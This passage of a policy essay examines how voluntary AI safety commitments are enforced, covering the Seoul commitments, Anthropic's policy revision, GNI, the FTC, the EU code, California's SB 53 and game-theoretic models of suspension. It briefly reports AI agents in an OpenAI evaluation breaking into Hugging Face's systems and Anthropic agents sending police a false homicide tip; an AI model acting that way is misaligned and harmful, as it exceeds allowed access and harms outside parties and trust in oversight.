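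An auditor with access to the company's test results and internal decisions could judge much more reliably whether it has broken its commitment. The Seoul text requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also lets companies withhold sensitive details from the public, though they should still share them with trusted parties such as their home governments. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) says it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks and argues for hiring outside reviewers to check. Anthropic and G42 had committed to such reviews by May 2025. A company that hires its own reviewer still has some influence over the result, but the reviewer sees evidence that other outsiders do not.

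### When a company changes its promise

A company can also avoid a breach by changing what it has promised. The Seoul text's revision clause allows companies to evolve their approaches, which it describes in parentheses "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII". How much a company can change depends on that phrase, because those paragraphs contain all eight commitments, including the one about not developing or deploying a model.

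On a broad reading, a company may revise any of the eight commitments if it publishes its reasons, and only the three general outcomes they serve, such as managing risks effectively, are fixed. On a narrow reading, a company may adopt a better test or move a threshold, but it must still keep the eight commitments. The wording in parentheses favours the broad reading. The narrow reading fits the rest of the text better, because a promise about extreme danger would be worth little if a company could withdraw it just by publishing its reasons.

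Anthropic's policy change of February 2026 is a good test case for this question. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which METR lists as the company's safety framework, had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

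Anthropic did not break its policy simply by changing it, because the policy was its own document, though people who had relied on the old pledge might still feel misled. It is harder to say whether the change broke the promise Anthropic made in Seoul. In Anthropic's favour, it published the new version, as the revision clause requires, and the word "pause" never appears in the Seoul text. But the clause justifies revisions by "the evolving state of the science", and a rival's progress is a competitive reason. The new policy also seems to allow Anthropic to continue developing a model when the safeguards are not good enough, which the Seoul promise rules out.

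This revision is probably best described as formally permitted but doubtful in substance, and not yet as a breach. Anthropic would clearly break the Seoul promise, at least on the narrow reading, if it kept developing a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. Contract law sometimes treats an announcement that someone will not perform as an immediate breach, but the refusal must be fairly definite, and Anthropic had said only what it would do in circumstances that might never arise.

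### Applying the wording to the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody seriously disputes that this was a safety failure, but whether it also broke a commitment depends on which commitment one considers.

Several of the Seoul commitments might apply. OpenAI had promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their life, including before and during training where appropriate, and to consider how well its safeguards worked. It had also promised to set out how it would keep risks within its thresholds and to give enough resources to the people responsible. An intrusion during an evaluation suggests something went wrong with at least one of these. But they are mostly promises to have and follow good processes, and a company with good processes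 can still have an accident. A judge would want to know whether OpenAI had considered that its agents might get out, what it had done to prevent that, and whether staff had ignored any warnings.

The promise not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous fits less well. OpenAI was testing the agents, which is arguably part of development but not deployment, and the judge would still have to show that the risk exceeded OpenAI's own threshold. The Seoul signatories also affirmed that they would invest in cybersecurity to protect their own unreleased model weights, but this does not cover a break-in at another company.

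The general heading above the first five commitments may be the best basis for a complaint, because it requires companies to manage risks "effectively". If that word sets a standard for results, the intrusion counts against OpenAI even if its procedures appeared adequate. But a single failure can't show that risk management was ineffective overall, and the text does not specify how many failures would.

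The White House Accord would have been easier to apply because it has language on hacking, but OpenAI signed it more than two months after the July intrusion. The accord therefore did not apply to that intrusion, though it might cover a similar one today.

OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on the incident in August, so there was far more evidence than usual. But nobody had the job of comparing that evidence with the Seoul commitments and deciding whether they had been broken.

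### The Global Network Initiative

Another part of the technology industry has given someone the job of deciding whether a company has broken its commitment. The Global Network Initiative (GNI), founded in 2008, brings companies together with human rights groups, investors and academics. Its member companies, which include Google, Meta and Microsoft, promise to respect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or censorship.

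Every few years, an independent assessor examines each company's policies and how it handled particular cases, such as a government's demand for a user's messages, and writes a report for GNI's board. The company chooses the assessor from those GNI has accredited and pays for the work. The board, which includes company representatives and people from the other groups, then decides whether the company is making good-faith efforts to implement GNI's principles, with improvement over time.

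This procedure establishes who judges and by what standard. The standard is quite forgiving, since a company can handle one case badly and still pass if it is making an honest effort and improving. Under a similar rule for AI, the Hugging Face intrusion would not automatically mean that OpenAI had broken its commitment. The board would ask what OpenAI had done to prevent the intrusion and what it changed afterwards.

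GNI published the results of its first three rounds of assessments in 2014, 2016 and 2020. They covered three, five and eleven companies respectively, and every company passed. These 19 decisions are too few to establish that the board never fails anyone. If each assessment independently had a 10% chance of failure, there would still be a 0.9^19 = 14% chance that all 19 would be passes. With a 20% chance of failure, that chance falls to about 1%. The record therefore makes it unlikely that the board is very strict, although it could also mean that companies join only when they expect to pass.

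Outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right, because GNI keeps the full assessment reports confidential and publishes only a summary. Companies can also withhold some information from the assessor, such as material that is legally privileged or that national security law forbids them to share. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left GNI in October 2013 over this problem. Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance had shown that companies might be unable to tell fellow members about important government demands, and the foundation no longer felt able to vouch for them.

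There are good reasons for confidentiality. An AI company will probably show an assessor more of its security measures and test results if it knows they won't be published, and some of those results could help people build weapons. But confidentiality also means the public has to trust the board, and at GNI half the board's members come from the companies. If the board published its reasons, with dangerous or legally protected details removed, outsiders could at least see which promise it considered and why the company passed.

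### How sure the judge should be

Courts adjust the required level of certainty to what is at stake. Most civil claims need only be more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A body judging AI companies could likewise require less evidence to open an inquiry than to announce a breach. Otherwise a company could prevent an inquiry by keeping its records secret, since nobody outside would have enough evidence to start one.

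Even a fairly good reviewer can make more false findings of breach than correct ones. Suppose companies have broken ten of the 100 commitments a reviewer examines. The reviewer catches 80% of the breaches but also wrongly reports a breach for 10% of the commitments that were kept. This produces eight correct findings and nine false ones. False findings are unfair, and they also weaken deterrence because a company can be punished even if it keeps its promise.

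Now suppose the body announces a breach only if a second, equally good reviewer independently agrees. On average, there would be 6.4 correct findings and 0.9 false ones, so about 88% of the findings would be right. But the body would miss 3.6 of the ten real breaches instead of two. That seems acceptable if a company could lose its membership over the finding, but perhaps not if the only result is a request for more information.

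The improvement from using two reviewers depends on them making different mistakes. If both rely on documents that the company wrote about itself, as the two White House scorers did, a misleading document could lead both to the same wrong conclusion. It would be better for the second reviewer to have other evidence, such as staff interviews or a new test of the model.

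## What happens today to a company that breaks its commitment?

There is no public record of an AI accord or membership body suspending or expelling a company. A company that breaks its commitment remains listed as a signatory or member, and any penalty has to come from an outside authority, such as a consumer protection agency, a state attorney general or the European Commission. These authorities can act only if the company also broke a law by breaking its commitment.

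### No recorded removals

Two standing organisations, the Frontier Model Forum and the Partnership on AI, could in principle remove a member. The Partnership on AI is a non-profit that technology companies founded in 2016, and it now also includes universities and civil society groups.

The Frontier Model Forum publishes its criteria for applicants, but no rule for a member that later stops meeting them. Disciplining members isn't among its three mandates, which are to identify best practices, advance safety science and help organisations share information. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* says the board must approve every new partner, but doesn't mention whether the board can remove one. Partnership on AI's *Updated bylaws expand size and grow diversity of voices on board* describes changes to who sits on the board.

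Neither organisation seems to publish its full bylaws, where a removal rule would normally appear. US tax-exempt organisations must show their applications for that status to anyone who asks, and the applications usually include the bylaws in force at the time. Either organisation may therefore have a removal rule that few outsiders have read.

A body could also have pushed a member out privately, perhaps by asking it to resign. The other members would probably hear about it and might become more careful, but a private removal would not convince the public that the body enforces its commitments.

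### Two resignations from the Partnership on AI

The search company Baidu, the Partnership's first and only Chinese member, joined in 2018 and left in 2020. Slashdot's *Baidu Breaks Off an AI Alliance Amid Strained US-China Ties* (2020) quotes a WIRED report in which the Partnership's executive director said that Baidu had cited a weaker financial outlook and hoped to return in 2021.

The membership fee is not a very convincing explanation for Baidu's departure. *Baidu leaves Partnership on AI* gives WIRED's estimate that companies paid a few hundred thousand dollars for membership, and puts Baidu's 2019 revenue at $15.4 billion. A fee of $300,000 would have been about 0.002% of that. Experts thought US-China tension had more to do with the decision. Either way, Baidu left by choice, and nobody had accused it of breaking the Partnership's rules.

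The digital rights group Access Now resigned in the same year, after about a year as a member. In its resignation letter, it complained that civil society's role in the Partnership was shrinking and that membership had not changed how the companies behaved. Access Now also wanted outright bans on technologies such as facial recognition, which the Partnership's members could not agree on.

### When a broken promise counts as deception

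Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in American commerce. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the ban, explained in a 1983 policy statement what it must show.

1. A company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead consumers. The FTC's examples include failing to perform promised services.
2. The conduct would probably mislead consumers who were acting reasonably in the circumstances.
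3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. A company that sincerely made a promise and then failed to keep it can still have misled its customers.

The FTC would have a strong case against an AI company whose sales page told hospitals that independent experts test every model before release, if the company then skipped the tests. The case would be harder if the chief executive had made the promise only at a White House ceremony, because the FTC would have to show that it was likely to mislead consumers, many of whom never heard it. A promise might also be too vague for a reasonable person to rely on, such as a promise to manage risks "effectively".

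Materiality is another difficulty. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about safety matter to consumers, but many AI commitments protect people other than the customer. Someone choosing a chatbot to help with tax forms may not care whether the developer has checked that it can't help a stranger make a biological weapon. The promise might matter more to a bank or a government department, which has to justify its choice of supplier.

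The usual remedy is an order to stop. In November 2026 the FTC announced a proposed settlement with Stream Auto Outlet, a car dealership group that it accused of advertising prices below what buyers had to pay. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Blog Updates* (2026) reports that the proposed order would prohibit the group from misrepresenting its prices and require it to show the real price prominently. The FTC had sent the group a warning letter in March.

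The FTC generally cannot collect a civil penalty for a first deception of this kind, but a company that breaks the resulting order faces a penalty of over $50,000 per violation. Facebook settled charges in 2011 that it had broken its privacy promises to users. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating the order from that settlement. These are graduated sanctions, penalties that start small and grow with repeated breaches, although the eight years between Facebook's two settlements is a long gap.

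The same law applies to false claims of membership. In 2014 the FTC settled with 12 companies that had claimed to be currently certified under Safe Harbor, a transatlantic privacy programme, when their certifications had lapsed. The FTC could bring a similar case against a company that kept advertising its membership in an AI body after the body suspended it.

### The FTC's investigation of AI companies

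On 30 September 2026, the day after the White House Accord was signed, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation began in the summer, so it was not a response to the accord. It also began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*.

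On 14 October the FTC sent civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena, to Anthropic and OpenAI. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing an unnamed source, that each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The request for marketing material fits a deception case, because the FTC would need to compare what the companies told customers with what they did. On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies.

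By early November, the FTC had announced no formal action against Anthropic or OpenAI and had given no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). When the FTC confirmed the investigation, it did not say whether it had found any violations, according to Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026). It isn't publicly known whether the FTC is examining promises the companies made in accords. The FTC could also bring an unfair-practices case without relying on any promise, if it could show that a company had caused consumers substantial harm they couldn't reasonably avoid.

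Infobae reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson believes companies must answer for harm their chatbots cause, and that logs showed the systems following instructions rather than acting on their own. If that is right, a company can't easily blame the model for that harm.

The investigation also covers METR, the non-profit evaluator that both companies used to analyse incidents involving their agents. The FTC may just want METR's evidence. But if this work can bring outside evaluators under investigation, they could become more reluctant to take it on or to write frankly about what they find.

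Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it warned investors in its filing that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change its models. An investigation can therefore cause trouble for a company even without a finding. State officials can also act separately from the FTC. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that it had misled users about ChatGPT's safety.

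### The EU code and the fines behind it

The EU's code of practice is backed by law because it describes one way to fulfil duties that the AI Act already imposes on companies providing general-purpose models in the EU. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all these providers, while the safety and security chapter is only for those whose models are capable enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. A provider signs by sending a form to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

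A signatory can use the code to demonstrate compliance until harmonised EU technical standards exist. The Commission has said it will concentrate on checking whether signatories follow the code, which gives them a clearer idea of what it will ask for. It must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. However, by the code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

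Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It must still fulfil all its duties under the Act and show by other means that it does so. The Commission expects companies that do not sign to explain how their measures compare with those in the code, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright requirements. Declining to sign therefore mainly brings extra paperwork and scrutiny, which a company of Meta's size can handle.

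Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. The fine is for violating the Act, so a signatory that departed from the code might avoid one by showing that it met the same duty in another way. Meta, which did not sign the code, faces the same maximum percentage as the companies that did.

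The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Losing access to European customers would hurt a company far more than losing its place on a list of signatories. But the Commission has had these enforcement powers for only a few months, so it is too early to tell how readily it will use them.

### California makes companies follow their own frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. If a developer fails to follow its own framework, only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is up to $1 million per violation.

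For the developers it covers, SB 53 supplies much of the enforcement that the Seoul promise to publish a framework lacked. It also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they have followed their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

An early dispute shows that companies can still argue over the wording of their frameworks. In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity capability. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. A company that writes an ambiguous rule can hardly expect everyone to accept its interpretation, but the attorney general would have to persuade a court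 that OpenAI's reading was wrong.

A developer can also change its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This leaves developers with an incentive to make vague promises. A company risks a penalty if it skips one of ten specific tests it promised, but it is much harder to show that it has broken a promise of "appropriate testing." The law requires frameworks to cover certain subjects, which limits how empty they can be, but it mostly lets developers decide how demanding to make them.

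The penalty is also small for large developers. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes. Several violations would cost more, and a lawsuit could reveal embarrassing internal documents. The money alone seems unlikely to stop a company from releasing an important model.

### Pressure from ratings, employees and customers

Ratings have had limited success so far. Of the Seoul signatories that missed the deadline for a safety framework, only Nvidia had published one by November 2025, although METR's public list made it easy to see which companies had not. Embarrassment may have helped prompt Nvidia to publish, but the company had signed so late that it may just have needed more time.

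Employees can notice a breach that an outside rater would miss. In September 2026 an Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause in development, and the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI then called for a slower pace, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry*. The resignation may have influenced them, although some critics thought they were trying to please investors before their companies sold shares to the public.

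Employees take a risk when they speak out. In October three OpenAI researchers said the company had fired them and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI replied that the researchers had violated its policies on handling sensitive information. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the law, but does not protect every public criticism of an employer.

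Customers have the most direct power over a company's income, but they show little sign of using it. Anthropic had more than 1,900 customers who had each paid it at least $1 million over the previous year, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. That was nearly double the number in April, even though Anthropic had disclosed security failures since then and, earlier in the year, had dropped its pledge to pause. Its sales might have grown faster without those events, so customers were not necessarily indifferent to them. Customers who object to one developer's failures may also have no better alternative, because several of the leading developers had reported similar problems.

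### Two readings of the White House Accord's silence

Critics take the White House Accord's lack of penalties as a sign that companies can ignore it. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". Sarah Myers West of the research group AI Now, a former FTC adviser, objected that it lacked the Biden-era commitments' specific guidelines for tests and transparency reports. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, worried that companies could unduly pressure their internal teams and the evaluators they hire.

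Supporters see the accord as a common starting point. The National Law Review points out that independent testing and board oversight are already familiar in finance and other industries. It argues that a duty to have effective controls could last longer than detailed technical rules, which new models would soon make obsolete. Congress could turn the accord's four layers into law and add what they lack, such as standards for auditors and rules on reporting. The accord lends this view some support by stating that codifying the steps may eventually make sense.

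Some founders and investors like the accord for the opposite reason. At an event in San Francisco, they welcomed the government's hands-off approach because they expected it to increase profits for companies building AI defence and security systems. They would probably be less supportive if Congress made the four layers compulsory.

The critics are right about the accord as it stands, and the supporters' argument depends on what legislators do next. Legislators have turned a voluntary commitment into law before, at least in part. California's governor signed SB 53 about 16 months after companies promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks, and the law made a similar promise binding on the largest developers. But in December 2025 President Trump signed an order aimed at blocking state AI regulation, so other states may find it harder to do the same.

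The administration has also made demands that go beyond the accord. In October, after Anthropic disclosed that its agents had sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police, the White House said that notifying the government and fixing the problem were "not optional". Curi reports that the Super Intelligence Force announced that all AI companies had to do both immediately when incidents occur, but she mentions no penalty for failing to.

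Until the accord becomes law, its promise of outside audits may be the easiest part to enforce indirectly. Because the auditors' reports can stay private, the public will often have only a company's word that it passed. If a company told customers it had passed an audit it had failed, the FTC could treat that as a false claim about its product. A company that never hired an auditor and kept quiet about it would be harder to pursue, because the FTC would have to show that the original promise had misled consumers.

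## When would the threat of suspension change a company's behaviour?

A company considering breaking an expensive safety promise can compare what it would save with what it would lose if the other members suspended it. A simple model makes this comparison precise. It leaves out courts, regulators and conscience, so it covers only what the threat of suspension could achieve alone.

### A model of suspension

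In each period, which might be a year, a member pays a cost to keep its promise and receives an exclusive benefit, which only members get. A member that breaks its promise saves that period's cost but risks suspension. While suspended, it loses the benefit but also stops paying the cost. It then returns and keeps its promise. Like most businesses, it values money now more than money later.

The model needs five symbols:

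- c is the cost of keeping the promise for one period.
- b is the exclusive benefit of membership for one period.
- p is the probability that a breach leads to suspension.
- T is the number of periods that a suspension lasts.
- d is the value today of receiving 1 in the next period.

A suspended company loses b − c in each period. The first loss comes in the next period, so it is worth d(b − c) today. The second is worth d²(b − c), and so on up to the last period of the suspension. These losses add up to (b − c) × d(1 − d^T)/(1 − d). Because the company faces them only with probability p, it does better to keep its promise if

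c ≤ p(b − c) × d(1 − d^T)/(1 − d).

As an invented example, suppose that keeping the commitment costs a company c = 10 per period and membership is worth b = 15. A breach saves the company 10 and has a p = 0.5 chance of leading to suspension, which would start in the next period. While suspended, the company loses the benefit of membership but also avoids the cost of compliance, so it loses 5 per period. If it discounts each future period by a factor of d = 0.9, a five-period suspension gives an expected loss of 9.2, which is less than the 10 it saves, so it breaks its promise. A six-period suspension raises the expected loss to 10.5, which is enough for the company to keep it.

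| Length of suspension | Expected loss if p = 0.5 | Lowest p that deters a breach |
|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 4.3 | None |
| 3 periods | 6.1 | 82% |
| 5 periods | 9.2 | 54% |
| 6 periods | 10.5 | 47% |
| 10 periods | 14.7 | 34% |
| Permanent expulsion | 22.5 | 22% |

A two-period suspension would not deter a breach even if every breach led to one, because the company would lose 8.6 from the suspension and save 10 by breaching. Under permanent expulsion, the company would lose 45, the value of membership from the next period on. Expulsion therefore deters a breach only if p, the probability that a breach leads to it, is at least 10/45, or about 22%.

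This bar is harder to meet than it may sound, because p depends on three steps. Someone has to notice the breach, someone has to establish that it was one, and the members have to vote for the penalty. If each step had a 60% chance of success, p would be 0.6³, or 21.6%, and even permanent expulsion would narrowly fail to deter the company. No AI body has publicly removed a member so far, so a company might reasonably put p much lower.

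A company can also gain much more from a breach than the cost it saves. If skipping some tests let it release a model before its rival, the breach might be worth 50 instead of 10. Even certain and permanent expulsion would not deter it then, since the company would lose only 45. Impatience also weakens the threat. With the original numbers, permanent expulsion no longer deters a breach once d falls below 0.8, and a company that expects the next two years to decide the race may well discount later years more steeply than that.

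Suspension would be far more effective if the company had to keep complying throughout it before it could return. In the basic model, suspension frees the company from its promise, so it loses only b − c per period. If it had to keep paying the cost of compliance, it would lose the full benefit of 15 in each period, and two periods would be enough to deter a breach (an expected loss of 12.8) instead of six. The company would also have good reason to accept these terms, because two periods of compliance without benefits would cost it 19, while renewed membership would be worth 40.5 at the start of the suspension.

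### False findings

If the body sometimes suspends members that kept their promise, as well as those that broke it, complying protects a company less, and membership is worth less because the company may later lose it unfairly.

Let q be the probability that the body wrongly suspends a member that has kept its promise. The condition becomes

c ≤ (p − q)(b − c) × d(1 − d^T)/(1 − d + qd(1 − d^T)).

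The first effect appears in the first bracket, and the second appears in the extra term at the end. With the same numbers as before and q = 5%, a suspension has to last ten periods to deter a breach, up from six. With q = 10%, no suspension is long enough. Even permanent expulsion brings an expected loss of only 9.5, because an honest member could expect to last only about ten periods before the body expelled it by mistake.

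Avoiding false accusations can therefore matter more than catching every breach. In the earlier example, a reviewer catches 80% of breaches and wrongly accuses 10% of honest companies, so the body needs a six-period suspension. If two such reviewers must agree, they catch 64% of breaches but wrongly accuse only 1% of honest companies, and a five-period suspension is enough.

### What would a frontier developer lose?

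The model's results depend almost entirely on the benefits of membership (b) being clearly larger than the costs of compliance (c). If the two are equal, a suspended company loses nothing. With the original numbers, permanent expulsion works only if b is at least 12.2, about 22% more than c.

Here c means only the extra cost of the promise. A company that would test its models anyway loses nothing by promising to and needs no threat. But suppose the promise adds a month of testing for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, and a new model would raise that revenue by 10%. The month's delay costs about $167 million in sales, before subtracting any expenses the delay avoids. If the developer released one such model a year, membership would have to be worth about $204 million a year to it for the threat of suspension to work. That is roughly 400 times what each of the Frontier Model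 Forum's six members would have paid in 2025 if they had split its operating revenue equally. Companies may get far more from the Forum than they pay, but nobody has published an estimate.

If an AI safety accord makes a catastrophe less likely, everyone is safer, including companies that never joined and companies that the members expelled. This is the accord's most important benefit, but it doesn't count towards b. The same is partly true of public trust in the industry. An expelled developer would keep these gains without having to contribute to them, so a body that wants to deter breaches needs something it can withhold.

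Shared incident reports are the obvious benefit to withhold, and the Forum's members already have an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities and threats. A suspended developer might learn about a new attack on its safeguards weeks after its competitors. But withholding the reports would also punish the developer's users. If the members discovered a way to make any chatbot explain how to build a weapon, it would be irresponsible to keep that from a suspended company with hundreds of millions of users. The members would also stop receiving the suspended company's reports, which could be the most useful if it had the most capable model. They could share urgent warnings with everybody and withhold only routine research, but then b would be smaller.

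A label could be worth much more if customers demanded it. If banks and hospitals bought only from members, a suspended developer would immediately lose sales. AI customers have shown little sign of caring about safety promises so far, and a lax body may attract companies that want its label without having to meet strict rules. Customers would also have to value the label more than the product. If the best model came from a suspended company, some buyers would probably drop the requirement.

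Only a government can offer members legal protection. A legislature might, for instance, require courts to presume that a member had taken reasonable care if someone sued it over an accident. This could easily be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a large developer, and taking it away would cost the other members nothing. The European code of practice offers a weak version by giving signatories a simpler way to demonstrate compliance, but Meta evidently decided that it could do without that. A stronger version would make every finding more consequential, because courts would in effect be relying on the body's judgement and a false finding could ruin a small developer.

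### Would the other members carry out the threat?

Suspending a leading developer could hurt the members who vote for it. The accord would cover less of the industry, and the suspended developer could skip the tests it had promised. The remaining members would have to compete with a faster rival while keeping their own promises. Laws such as California's would still bind the suspended developer, which limits the damage, but they don't cover everything in the accord.

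Suppose that each member gains 3 per period from the leading developer's restraint and 0.1 from a minor developer's. If a suspended company drops its restraint, every other member loses 12.7 from a six-period suspension of the leader and 0.4 from an equal suspension of the minor developer. Enforcing the rules also makes the remaining members more likely to keep their promises. If that benefit is worth 5 to each member, they will suspend the minor developer and forgive the leader.

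The leader can work this out too. If it thinks there is a 40% chance that the others would carry out a justified suspension, its p falls from 0.5 to 0.2, below the 0.22 needed for even permanent expulsion to deter it. The same rules might therefore deter only the small members.

In the standard theory of repeated games, any number of sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish whoever cheats. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), the economist Scott Barrett applies this theory to treaties between countries and adds the requirement that the punishers must not prefer, as a group, to renegotiate. Suppose 50 countries agree to stop cutting pollution for good if one of them cheats. Once one has cheated, all of them would be better off making a new agreement than carrying out the threat. Every country knows this beforehand, so the threat deters nobody.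 The problem gets worse with more members, because punishing one country then hurts more of the others.

Barrett also finds that declining to take part in a treaty is harder to deter than failing to comply with it. In Barrett's model, the worst a cheat can do to the other members is to behave as if it had left, so a treaty that can stop members from leaving can also stop them from cheating. Easy exit is therefore a serious difficulty for AI accords, because a company that can resign at any time without penalty has little reason to fear expulsion.

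Barrett warns against carelessly extending the theory from countries to companies. Companies whose cooperation is legal can write it into a contract and ask a court to enforce it, whereas no court can force a country to accept a punishment. AI companies could solve part of the problem with a contract that requires each of them to pay a deposit, which an independent panel could confiscate after a breach. This would hurt the offender without releasing it from its promise, and the other companies would not have to carry out a punishment that also hurts them. None of the accords has such an arrangement.

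### Small coalitions and penalties on outsiders

Barrett's best-known result is that agreements that no outside party can enforce tend to be either small or ineffective. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) used two models, one of countries deciding whether to sign and one of repeated cooperation with renegotiation. In both models, when many countries shared the resource, a treaty could do little to improve on the outcome without cooperation.

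*The economics of international agreements* (Barrett, 1995), a report for the UN Food and Agriculture Organization, works through an example with ten identical countries. Each can pay to reduce pollution, and every reduction benefits all ten. Without a treaty, each country earns 3,800. The table shows what happens as countries sign a treaty and choose reductions that maximise the signatories' joint earnings.

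| Signatories | Each signatory earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 3,800 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| 3 | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| 4 | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| 9 | 16,600 | 32,600 |
| 10 | 20,000 | – |

A third country is willing to sign because it earns 4,600 either way. A fourth would earn 5,600 by signing and 6,200 by staying out, so it stays out, and the treaty stops at three members. All ten countries would be far better off if everyone signed, but any one of them could then raise its earnings from 20,000 to 32,600 by leaving. The three-member treaty raises the countries' total earnings from 38,000 to 57,200, only about 12% of the gain they would make if all ten signed.

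The mechanism resembles a mild form of suspension. When a country leaves, the remaining signatories reduce pollution less, which harms the country that left. The threat is credible because reducing less is in the signatories' own interest, but the harm is too small to keep a large group of countries from leaving.

The number three depends on particular assumptions about costs and benefits. Under other assumptions, the FAO report finds that stable treaties can have anywhere from no members to all countries, though large ones form only when cooperation would achieve little. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) takes a more general approach and finds that large coalitions can be stable if costs follow a different pattern. The exact limit therefore deserves little weight for AI. The worry that large agreements achieve little still applies, since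 20 companies signed the Seoul commitments, perhaps partly because the commitments required little beyond what many of them already intended to do. But there are only a handful of frontier developers, so even a small coalition could cover a good part of the frontier.

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposes holding a large group of countries together by penalising those that stay out. Members would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a tariff on all imports from non-members. Because the tariff is an external penalty, one from outside the climate problem, members could punish a country without polluting more themselves.

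Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 regions with four possible carbon prices and tariffs from 0% to 10%. No region joined without a tariff. In one example, with a carbon price of $25 per ton and the other high-income countries already in, joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out without a tariff, but $44.1 billion a year better off with a 4% tariff. At that carbon price, tariffs of 3% or more achieved all the potential gains from cooperation.

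A very demanding club, with a carbon price of $100, did worse. Most regions preferred to pay the tariff, which few countries charged because the club was small. At tariffs of up to 9%, this club achieved no more than one with a carbon price of $50. An AI accord with very strict rules could fail in the same way if most developers decided membership was not worth it.

Small tariffs also benefit the countries that impose them, at least if nobody retaliates, as the model assumes. Most other sanctions hurt both sides. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a government that bought models only from members, or insurers that charged non-members more. Members would then gain customers whenever they suspended a rival, so they would be much more willing to do it, perhaps too willing. Competitors who profit from a suspension have a reason to find breaches that did not happen, which raises q. They could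 also face legal action under competition law if they agreed to cut off an outsider.

### Starting with small penalties

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared water, forests and pastures successfully for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she lists graduated sanctions among eight principles that these communities tend to follow. The first penalty is usually surprisingly small, but the last can be banishment.

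The suspension model implies that a small first penalty is a mistake. Suppose the body only warns a company after the first finding and expels it permanently after the second. With the original numbers, a company that has been warned will keep its promise, because its expected loss from expulsion is greater than what it would save by breaking the promise. But a company with a clean record will break its promise in every period until somebody catches it, which takes two periods on average.

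The small penalties puzzled Ostrom too, because she had studied policing, where economists stressed that a penalty should outweigh the gain from the crime. Her later chapter, *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, explains the first penalty mainly as a way to give people information. Many people will follow a rule as long as they believe that most others do. A small fine shows the offender that others are watching and would notice the next offence, and it reassures everyone else that they are not the only ones obeying. A heavy fine for an honest mistake could make the offender resentful and less cooperative.

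Both views can be right, because they concern different kinds of members. The suspension model describes a company that will cheat whenever it benefits from doing so, while Ostrom's explanation fits one that wants to keep its promise but worries that its rivals won't. AI companies often claim to be the second kind. Small penalties also suit the current commitments, which are so vague that a company may sincerely misread what it promised. They are easier to carry out too, because members who would never expel a leading developer might still publish a finding against it or suspend it from a working group for six months.

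One of Ostrom's examples shows how much the exclusive benefit matters. Members of one federation of irrigation societies in Ilocos Norte, in the Philippines, had to work about 39 days a year without pay, partly to rebuild a dam that the river regularly destroyed. Attendance was about 94%. The societies' by-laws usually allowed them to suspend or expel members who failed in their duties and to confiscate their land. Many people in the area had no land, so losing a plot was a disaster, and others would gladly have taken it.

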